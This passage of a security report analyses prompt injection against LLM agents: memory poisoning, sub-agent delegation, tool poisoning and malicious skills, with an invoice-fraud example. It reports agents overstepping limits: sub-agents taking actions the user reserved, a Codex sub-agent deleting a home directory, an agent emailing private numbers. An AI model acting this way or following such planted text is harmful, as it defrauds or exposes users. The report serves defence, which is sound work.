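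The rule therefore covers the payment that Willison's conditions miss, but it relies on the user to notice a wrong account number. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm an action without checking it. A product's settings can also weaken the rule. When Matt Robb chose "allow always" for his keyboard sale in Muse, he removed the approval that an agent with all three properties needs.

The bunq case shows another gap in the rule. A banking assistant that only answers questions satisfies the rule because it has just properties A and B, but it could still show its user a phishing message. Meta places misinformation in an agent's answer outside the rule and counts it among the less serious results of injection. That seems to understate the risk when the answer appears in a banking app and prompts the customer to act.

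### Whether anyone can remove the flaw from the model

Both sets of conditions take for granted that the model will sometimes obey a stranger. The argument that nobody can fully prevent this within the model runs as follows:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one input.
2. Nothing in the model enforces which parts of that input may steer it.
3. The system is useful only if it reads what strangers write.
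4. An attacker can keep trying different wordings.
5. Some strangers will therefore sometimes steer the system.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defends the first two premises in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers solved a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries. The developer sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's words separately, so the database never runs those words as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can try to detect suspicious text, mark it as data, or train the model to disregard it, but these methods all try to add a distinction between commands and data that the technology lacks.

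Someone might one day build a model with separate inputs for instructions and data, which would probably stop crude attacks but would not solve the problem for invoices. A genuine invoice contains instructions to pay by the 30th, quote a reference number and perhaps use a new bank account. The assistant has to follow some of these and disregard others, and the choice depends on what the words mean and what the user wants. Unlike a database, which can store a customer's name without interpreting it, the assistant has to interpret the invoice to pay it.

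The premise about usefulness holds for most tasks people want from such a system, but the owner can reduce the exposure. Reading one invoice is less risky than reading the whole inbox. OpenAI advises Atlas users to make specific requests, because a broad one, such as reviewing all mail and doing whatever is needed, makes it easier for hidden text to redirect the agent.

The argument assumes that a learned tendency will have exceptions somewhere among the unlimited number of texts an attacker could write. Long experience with neural networks supports this assumption, but no theorem establishes it for every future model. David C likewise limits his description to current models, and writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

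His practical advice is nevertheless strict. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with this one. He says they should assume that an attacker might gain use of every tool the model can call, and should constrain those tools with fixed code, which a later section examines. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" injection.

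OpenAI reached a similar view in the same month, December 2025. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering on the web. It is more optimistic than the NCSC, however, because it expects to find new attacks before criminals do, train its models against them, and keep making attacks harder. Since OpenAI sells the agents, its admission is more credible than its optimism. By March 2026, it had also moved closer to the NCSC on design, and recommended that developers build systems that limit the damage a successful manipulation can do.

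### How far training lowers the success rate

The most common reply to this argument is that a flaw can become rare enough to tolerate. Model makers train their systems on examples of injection and reward them for ignoring it. OpenAI has automated part of this work with a language model that writes attacks, tries them on a simulated agent, and revises them after reading the agent's reasoning. In one resulting attack, a planted email caused the Atlas agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against attacks of this kind and released the improved version to all Atlas users.

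Researchers have measured progress largely with AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, including a bank. In one bank task, which resembles the plumber's invoice example, the agent has to read a bill from a file and pay it. The tester plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as the bill or a transaction, and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as a transfer to another account. AgentDojo was valuable because it measured completed actions, while earlier tests had often looked only for a forbidden phrase. However, its standard attacks are now old and public, so developers can prepare for them.

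Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such preparation can be. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, ten against injection and two mainly against jailbreaks. Most had been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The team used *adaptive* attacks, which change in response to the defence. A program repeatedly generates attacks, scores the results, and varies the most promising ones.

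| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the context | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for AgentDojo's standard attacks |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95%, also against as little as 1% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96%, against 2% for the standard attacks |
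| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters that look for malicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the defence |

The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

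Unlike an ordinary fraudster, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's suspicion rating for each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually learns nothing unless the attack works, though he can get some of that feedback by subscribing to the same product and practising on his own account. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence about how often a consumer's assistant will fail.

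The scores have improved considerably since then. Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. TechFeed reports on a second test, which Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, one British and one American. It has 1,130 attacks that work across many settings and 28 scenarios that cover coding, using tools and operating a computer screen. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

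Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios do not establish a success rate of zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything a browser agent might meet, a true success rate of about 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in 20. The sample is also not random, because Anthropic chose the scenarios. The Gray Swan test uses existing attacks, so it reveals less about an attacker who spends weeks on this particular model. Schneier's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, is a more defensible summary than The Decoder's "may have solved".

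Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A personal assistant that books travel and fills in forms is more like the second setting.

Safeguards around the model account for part of the improvement. Anthropic tested an earlier browser agent with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards added. To interpret a published rate, readers therefore need to know whether it describes the model or the whole product.

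They should also hesitate to compare companies, because a company that publishes its failures in detail can look worse than one that publishes nothing. In a survey of documents published by the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of use, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks on connected apps. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Products also continued to fail when outsiders tested them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

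### Small probabilities and repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.1% per attempt sounds safe, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, the chance that all *n* = 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% after 693 attempts.

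Real attempts are not independent, so the published test results differ from the formula's predictions. The last column of the table gives the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
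| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by attempt 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan's two tests use different attacks, which partly explains the fall from 4.7% to 0.2%.

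The measured values are lower because some situations are easier to attack than others. Suppose one assistant in ten fails 1% of the time and the other nine never fail, so the average rate is still 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts on each assistant, the weak one has almost certainly failed, so an attacker who picks an assistant at random succeeds about 10% of the time, not the 63% the formula predicts. Whenever failure rates vary between targets, the formula overstates the danger to a randomly chosen one.

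The correction is less reassuring for the public than for any one user. If a fraudster sends one email to each of a million assistants, at an average success rate of 0.1%, he can expect about 1,000 successes whether or not the attempts are independent. The formula can also understate the danger because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from his failures, whereas Nasr and colleagues obtained their high success rates by learning from each failure.

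David C recommends that operators log what the model reads and which tools it calls, since a run of failed calls may reveal an attacker still refining his method. A company that hosts thousands of assistants can look for such patterns across all of them.

### The comparison with ordinary fraud

Another reply is that some attacks will succeed, but society already lives with fraud. Banks have never eliminated card fraud, but they limit payments, watch for unusual ones and refund many victims. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so it uses software to cap how much each customer can receive.

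The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and there are good reasons to doubt parts of it. A story that fools one bookkeeper may not fool the next, but millions of assistants can run on the same model, so a text that works on one has a fair chance of working on many others. Fraud is also tolerable largely because somebody can return the money, whereas the contents of a mailbox can't be made private again after a leak. The comparison is therefore reasonable for a payment of 180 euros under a strict limit, but poor for an assistant that can read ten years of correspondence.

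An example from OpenAI shows how serious the second kind of loss can be. In 2025, outside researchers told the company about an email that looked like a routine follow-up on a staff reorganisation but asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside service. With one user request, the attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that most of those it knows of fail because the model refuses. If the model complies, another mechanism tries to detect the outgoing data and either blocks it or asks the user.

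Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends partly on how many people attempt prompt injection. Google published the broadest evidence on this in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. They looked for phrases typical of known injections, had a Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens one such article by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

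Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Others were meant to improve a business's standing in AI answers or to keep AI systems away from a site. One sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files on a user's machine, and Google judged these crude and unlikely to work. The number of these malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts for them, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

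The security company Forcepoint found more determined attempts in the same month. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten examples from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that contained a payment link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and complete instructions for an agent with access to a payment account. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools. By August, criminals were developing such tools, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

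These studies count attempted attacks, so they don't measure how many succeeded. Google looked for known phrases, so it would have missed an attack that reads like normal business correspondence. Both companies also searched public web pages, not email, which is how the plumber's invoice arrives.

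## Stored memory and sub-agents as routes of attack

Hidden text in a stranger's email can still influence the model indirectly after the runtime drops the email from the context. The system may already have saved a note based on the email, which carries the text into later sessions. A sub-agent may also have read the email and passed its text to other parts of the system in a report.

### How text outlives the session that read it

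*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four ways in which text enters long-term memory. The model may save something on explicit command, or follow standing instructions to save whatever seems useful. The runtime may condense a long conversation into a summary, and the system may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. An assistant can therefore build up a large memory, much of it drawn from other people's messages, even if its user has never asked it to remember anything.

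Saved sessions and scheduled tasks have a similar effect. If the runtime stores full conversations, resuming one puts the text of every email in it back into the context. (A later section covers tests in which researchers forged such records.) An email that influenced the wording of a scheduled task can take effect when the task runs, possibly long afterwards.

*Memory poisoning* is an attack that puts false or harmful content into this storage to affect a later session. In ordinary prompt injection, the system reads the text and acts on it in the same session. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a test that separates reading from acting. The agent saves a planted instruction in one session, does unrelated work in the next two, and gets the chance to act on the instruction in a fourth. The runtime discards each conversation before the next begins. Otherwise the agent could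 reread the instruction in its history, and the test would measure ordinary injection.

A normal request usually triggers the malicious instruction stored in memory. In an example from *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user asks an agent questions about an outside document, and the agent saves a rule hidden in the document to its memory. When she later asks for a new calendar event, the agent adds the attacker's account to the guest list. Backdoors, covered in a later section, also have triggers but are part of the model's weights.

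### The invoice task with a false note in memory

Suppose that in March a fraudster posing as the plumber's office emails the user to say that the business has changed banks. The message is polite, gives a new account number and contains no hidden text. The assistant, which monitors the inbox, saves a note with the new number.

In April the real plumber sends a genuine invoice with his own account number. When the user asks the assistant to pay it, the runtime searches the memory for notes about the plumber and adds the false one to the context. The model now has two account numbers and, from the note, a plausible explanation for the difference, which is that the plumber hasn't updated his invoice template. If the model accepts that explanation, it proposes a payment of 180 euros to the fraudster. Checking who sent the invoice won't alert the user to the fraud, because the invoice is authentic.

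Deleting the March email does not remove the note, because the note is a separate text that the system wrote. Searching the memory for the email's wording may also miss the note. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the software that writes memories may summarise or rewrite its input.

The false number can also spread. After the payment, the assistant may save a record that it paid the plumber at the new account. When the next bill arrives, that record will look like confirmation from the user's own history. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of copying in five memory systems. They planted text tuned to each system, then recorded which notes came back in later sessions. Depending on the system, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved a copy the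 agent had made after the original attack. Deleting the first note would not have removed those copies.

To find and remove everything that descends from the March email, the owner needs a record of each note's source and of the other notes that were in the context when the system wrote it. Without this record, she may have to erase the whole memory.

### What the attackers needed and how often they succeeded

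Early studies assumed a powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. An attacker who can do that to a personal assistant has already broken into it or supplied one of its components.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attacker interacts with the agent as an ordinary user and leads it to store misleading records of its own reasoning. In one scenario, the agent later answers a question about one patient with another patient's data. The attack, called MINJA, requires a memory that all users share, so it could threaten a company-wide assistant, but a stranger normally cannot talk to someone else's private assistant.

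But he can send it an email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this with an attack they call GhostWriter. They built simulated office assistants from five memory designs and four language models, and gave each a working week of ordinary messages to remember. They then sent harmful emails or calendar invitations in 16 scenarios and followed each with an innocent request. In one scenario, which closely resembles the false bank details, an email announces that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the attacker a message the user meant for the colleague.

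*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents instead of emails and tested more capable models. Yang and colleagues planted a single text in one tool result, then gave the agent a sequence of further tasks.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentPoison* | The memory or knowledge base itself | Over 80% success with fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned |
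| Dong and colleagues | His own queries to an agent with shared memory | The agent stored 98.2% of the harmful records; 76.8% of attacks succeeded |
| Torres and colleagues | An email or calendar invitation | The assistants stored about 98% of the planted texts and acted on about 60% after retrieving them |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A document that the user gives the assistant | Between 3% and 66% of complete attacks succeeded when the later task was related to the planted note |
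| Yang and colleagues | One tool result | The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 9% to 46% of later tasks when memory started empty, and in 0% to 5% when it was already full |

These percentages measure different things. A poisoned note does harm only if the system saves it, retrieves it and acts on it, so the chance of a complete attack is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved).

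In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the notes meant to change an agent's actions. For related requests, the memory manager retrieved 94% of planted notes, and the model acted on 60% of those. Multiplied together, the three rates give about 3.7%, so quoting the 60% alone would overstate the risk. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same warning about this study. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of such notes, so an owner's risk depends heavily on which model writes the memory.

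The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each saved the planted note in 24 of 25 cases. This is good evidence that real products were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded.

Yang and colleagues also ran the attack after giving each system about 50 ordinary conversations to remember, which is probably closer to what a long-time user would face. The planted note was then one of many the system could retrieve. In these tests Letta, the most vulnerable system when its memory started empty, never carried out the attacker's goal in a later task. Memora did so in 5.3% of later tasks, but because each run contained many tasks, 45% of its runs included at least one such failure.

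However, a false note about a plumber only has to come up when the user pays the plumber. Pulipaka and colleagues found that for agent tasks the memory manager retrieved planted notes for at least 94% of related requests, but for at most 18% of unrelated ones. The invoice task therefore favours the attacker, even when the assistant has years of notes.

### Why a false fact is hard to filter

Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in two versions, one with commands and one with polite requests or false statements. When they asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of the commands but only 6% of the polite versions. DataFilter, a model trained to detect prompt injection, flagged no attacks in either version. Most of the same assistants believed politely worded false statements, even though a standard command from AgentDojo, the test environment described in the previous section,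 almost never worked on them.

The researchers' defence, AM-Sentry, uses a language model to judge each note before the system saves it and again before the system uses it. Under its strictest setting, complete attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three of the models and 20% with the smallest one, and the assistants did their ordinary work almost as well. Nobody has tested AM-Sentry against an attacker who knows how it works, and such knowledge can make a defence much less effective. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, optimised instructions not to save planted notes cut the attack's success rate against Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted.

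AM-Sentry's medium setting also has a weakness that matters for payments. It scores the danger of a note as

danger = type × (1 − origin),

where an instruction has a type score of 1.0 and contact information a score of 0.1. An email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. The system rejects a note if its danger reaches 0.6. An instruction from a stranger scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it. If the judge classes a new bank account as contact information, the same stranger's note scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. It would probably also pass the separate test of usefulness, since an assistant that pays bills needs account numbers. The strictest setting asks directly whether a note could change the agent's behaviour, which is a better question.

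### What a sub-agent inherits

When the central model delegates part of a task, the runtime gives the sub-agent a description of the work and a set of tools, and may also pass on files, notes and access to accounts. In the simplest design, the sub-agent can do everything the central model can.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the term "delegation without attenuation" for giving a sub-agent more authority than it needs and for longer than it should have it. In the paper's example, a central model summarises a confidential contract and hands the formatting to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs the text, but not access to the user's mailbox or bank account. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) points out that if an attacker hijacks a sub-agent with excessive authority, the damage can go far beyond the sub-agent's task.

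A sub-agent may also fail to inherit the user's restrictions. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this without an attacker, using 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work and reserved certain actions for herself. In one task, the system had to check and prepare pending supplier payments but issue none until she approved. A single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, while systems with a supervising model and sub-agents did so in 11.7%. With three levels of supervision instead of one, the rate rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

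More than 70% of the lost restrictions were lost at the first handoff, when the supervising model restated the request in its own words and passed on the goal but left out or weakened the restriction. When GPT-5.6 Sol supervised copies of itself, the system took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks, compared with 24.9% when the helper was the cheaper, weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. Sol dropped restrictions about as often in both arrangements, but as a helper it was more cautious than Nano about acting without them.

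A similar failure caused real damage in July 2026. According to Xu and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

### Reports that steer the central model

A sub-agent returns its results as text, which the runtime adds to the central model's context. If a stranger's email has hijacked the sub-agent, its report can contain the stranger's instructions without showing where they came from. The central model would see the sender's address if it read the email itself, but it receives the report from part of its own system.

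In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built such an attack on a company assistant. The assistant's central model had two helpers, one that queried a staff database and one that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database helper could read the private table only when an authorised employee was using the system. The attacker was not authorised to read it, but could put text in the public table.

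When an authorised employee asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database helper read the planted text. It then retrieved the private numbers and reported that they should be emailed to a certain address. The central model passed this instruction to the email helper, which sent the numbers to the attacker. Of the five models tested, all except Claude Sonnet 4 fell for at least one version of the attack. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of current failure rates, but newer systems still pass reports to the central model as text.

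The access control worked as designed, because the employee was entitled to see the numbers. The system did not check whether the numbers were allowed to leave the company or whether the order to send them came from her. In the invoice task, a mail helper might similarly report the amount and due date and add that the payment should go to a new account. The central model would then instruct the payment helper without having seen the email.

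### Authority for the wrong helper

A central model with several sub-agents has to decide which one does the work and whose advice to follow. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied how labels on the sub-agents affect this choice. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a central model worked with four sub-agents, one of which had a secret harmful or careless goal. The scenarios included malicious skills, injected web pages and poisoned memories. The labels could show each sub-agent's model, its performance tier, or whether it belonged to the same model family as the central model, and the researchers made some of them false. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of a central model and a runtime such as OpenClaw.

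The central model obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The difference was smaller for the system's final action, which the risky answer determined in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels. In the study's published examples, the group of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

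The most quoted result is that the central model still followed the risky helper in 72.0% of runs where another helper contradicted that helper, averaged over the 16 systems. That is a poor record, but such contradictions were unusual. The risky helper kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 runs, less than 3% of the total. More often, no other helper contradicted it.

An attacker can most easily mislead a sub-agent by planting text in something it reads, such as an email. Forging a sub-agent's label is harder in a hosted product where one company runs them all, but more plausible if the owner connects agents from several sources. In tests with one central model, Minimax-M3, proving that the labels were genuine increased the final harm under all three runtimes. A verified label shows which model is answering, but that model may still have read a malicious email. Hiding the labels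 improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the final harm rose slightly under two of the runtimes.

### When splitting the work improves security

Developers sometimes present a team of agents as safer than a single one, and it is safer when the agents have different authority. In the invoice example, one helper could read the mail without being able to pay, and another could pay without seeing the mail. A hidden instruction in the email would then reach only a model that cannot move money. If both helpers have the same logins and tools, an attacker who hijacks either one can do as much damage as by hijacking a single agent. The owner also faces the loss of restrictions that Xu and colleagues measured.

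*DelegateGuard* proposes that a trusted program turn the user's request into a set of permissions, which each handoff may reduce but never extend. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the agents themselves narrowed the permissions as they delegated. It stopped all the forbidden actions, but the agents removed so many permissions that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls it needed. Checking each call against the user's original request blocked at most 3.5% of the needed calls and still prevented most violations.

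Extra agents that only give second opinions offer limited protection. When Mao and colleagues required the central model to consult all four helpers, it accepted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the affected tasks instead of 63.8%, but the share in which the risk spread through the system fell by only five percentage points. The timing of corrections made a bigger difference. The risk spread in 13.4% of cases when the central model corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards.

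Giving each helper separate authority also fails if the central model passes instructions or data between them. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, the database helper could not send email and the email helper could not read the database, yet the numbers still leaked. The runtime can make this harder by accepting only a fixed form from the email helper, with an amount, a due date and an account number. This would block an instruction to email the bank statements, but it would still let through a fraudster's account number.

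## Malicious downloaded components

Owners extend an LLM-based operating system by installing components that other people have written, and some of those people are attackers. An attacker who writes a component is in a stronger position than one who emails instructions and hopes the model will follow them, because the owner has chosen to install the component and the system may use it in every later task.

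### What an owner can install

| Component | What runs as code | What the model only reads |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Any scripts in its folder, and any commands the model runs because the instructions call for them | A file of instructions, with a short description that helps the model decide when to load it |
| Plugin | A program that the runtime loads or calls | The names and descriptions of the functions it adds |
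| Tool server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) | The server program | The names and descriptions of its tools, and the results they return |
| Software package | The package itself, often as soon as another program installs or loads it | Usually nothing, apart from output that ends up in a tool result |

A software package is a bundle of reusable code from a public collection such as npm or PyPI. Owners rarely choose packages themselves, but the other components often depend on them. The next section covers downloaded model weights and adapters, which are also components, and flaws in the runtime's own code.

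A downloaded component's access depends on where its code runs. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill's scripts run on the owner's machine with the owner's full privileges, whereas MCP tools run on separately administered servers. A remote server can't read the owner's disk, but it receives whatever the model sends it. Some owners run tool servers on their own machines, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which these local servers made serious attacks possible.

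### Harm through code, wording or both

The owner installs a skill by copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The model then reads the folder's instructions and can run its scripts with the agent's existing access to files, logins and the network.

A skill can do harm through its code alone or its wording alone. Liu and colleagues found a calculator skill with an ordinary description but a script that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Unit 42 describes a skill whose instructions led agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that he could profit from launching a new token. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports two other skills that redefined what the agent was.

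Many harmful skills combine the two. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines a skill that supposedly worked with Yahoo Finance. It contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. But its instructions required the user to download and run a program from elsewhere, which was malware. VirusTotal detected it by using a language model to read the instructions.

Liu and colleagues counted 632 harmful elements in 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of the elements in the instruction file and 8.5% in executable code. The most common technique was to download and run an outside program, and the command for this often appears in the instruction file, so the 84.2% includes more than attempts to override the agent's other instructions. Of the 157 skills, 110 used the download technique without attempting an override, 16 attempted an override without using the download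 technique, and eight did both.

### Malicious, vulnerable and taken-over components

A *malicious* component is designed to do harm. A *vulnerable* component is written in good faith but has a flaw that someone else can exploit, such as a password left in the code. A *taken-over* component is also written in good faith, but becomes harmful after someone else gains control of the publisher's account, a web address the component relies on, or a package it uses.

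Updates can fix a vulnerable component, but they are also how a taken-over component usually becomes harmful, so owners can't simply install every update or refuse them all. Removing a component that was malicious from the start may not be enough. Unit 42 describes skills that set up a scheduled task on the owner's machine, and the task kept running after the owner deleted the skill. The owner also has to replace any passwords the skill could read.

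Published counts often combine careless and malicious components. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that about one skill in twenty shows likely malicious intent. Liu and colleagues object that the method behind the 5.2% figure could not distinguish malice from a developer's mistake.

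### How a component causes harm

In the most common attack, the attacker publishes a skill with a misleading name or description that resembles a trusted one or promises something popular. The skill's instructions list another program as a requirement, and the user or the agent installs that program from outside the store. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports 29 malicious skills with names imitating the command-line program of ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill store, and 17 others advertised as connecting the agent to Gmail and other Google services. On Macs, the extra program was Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

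*MalSkillBench* found that 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub had a false prerequisite, an outside program that supposedly had to be installed first. The attacker needed to control only the listing and the download site. Nobody checked the program before it ran, and it could then read most of what the owner could.

In *tool poisoning*, the attacker puts instructions in the description of a tool. The model's context contains the descriptions of all connected tools, so one description can influence how the model uses the others, even if the model never calls the attacker's tool. An attacker could write in a calendar tool's description that the system has to register every payment in the calendar before making it. The model would then send payment details to the calendar server, although the owner never gave that server access to the bank. A permission check on the payment tool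 would not help, because that tool is genuine and works as intended.

A component can also pass review and become malicious in a later update, which security researchers call a *rug pull*. In September 2025, researchers reported this in postmark-mcp, an unofficial tool server for sending mail through the Postmark service. Fifteen versions had worked as described before an update added a hidden recipient to every outgoing email. The attacker, who controlled the package, received copies of mail sent by users who had installed the update without checking it.

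A publisher may be able to change what a skill does without releasing a new version. Unit 42 examined money-radar, a skill that gave advice on banks, brokers and money transfers. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned him a commission. By editing that list, he could change the advice of every installed copy while the skill's files in the store stayed the same.

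A *compromised dependency* can make a component harmful without its author doing anything. Suppose a skill uses a package to read PDF files and does not specify a version. When the agent next installs the package, it gets the newest release, which an attacker may have altered. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declared dependencies, and 99% of them did not specify an exact version for at least one. In 75 skills, a dependency came from a host that someone else might be able to take over. Specifying an exact version prevents silent changes but also blocks security fixes until the author updates the skill.

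### The invoice reader

Suppose the user installs a skill called "invoice reader", which extracts the amount, due date and account number from attached invoices but has no payment function. She then asks the system to pay the plumber's genuine invoice for 180 euros.

| What the attacker controls | What happens | Missing safeguard | What the attacker reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's script | It reads the invoice correctly and also copies the mailbox token | Separation of scripts from stored credentials | The mailbox |
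| The skill's instructions | The model looks up the plumber's "current" account number on the attacker's website | A check against an independent source | 180 euros |
| The description of an unrelated tool | The model sends the invoice to the attacker's server before paying | A limit on what one tool's description can influence | The plumber's details and the user's address |
| An update to the skill | After months of honest work, it returns a false account number | A fixed version and a new review before each update | 180 euros, and probably later payments too |
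| The package that reads PDFs | The altered package runs inside the skill's script | Fixed and verified versions of all packages | Whatever the script can reach |

The skill does not need permission to pay, because the payment tool uses the account number the skill supplies. The user must approve the payment, but she may not notice that the number is wrong. If the runtime compared the number with one she had confirmed for an earlier bill, it would catch a false one, but it would not catch the theft of the token or the invoice.

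### How common malicious skills are

At the beginning of February 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. Its researcher Oren Yomtov validated each finding. The rates in the table below range from 0.16% to 11.9%, partly because the studies used different samples and definitions.

| Source | Sample | What it counts as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, early February 2026 | No formal definition, but its examples install malware, open a backdoor or steal credentials | 341, or 11.9% |
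| Koi, updated | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub, 16 February | As above | 824, or about 7.7% |
| VirusTotal | More than 3,016 OpenClaw skills, by 2 February | Signs of danger found by a language model, including careless code | "Hundreds", with 314 deliberately malicious skills from one publisher |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two other stores, January | Harmful behaviour in a test run, with evidence of intent | 157, or 0.16% |
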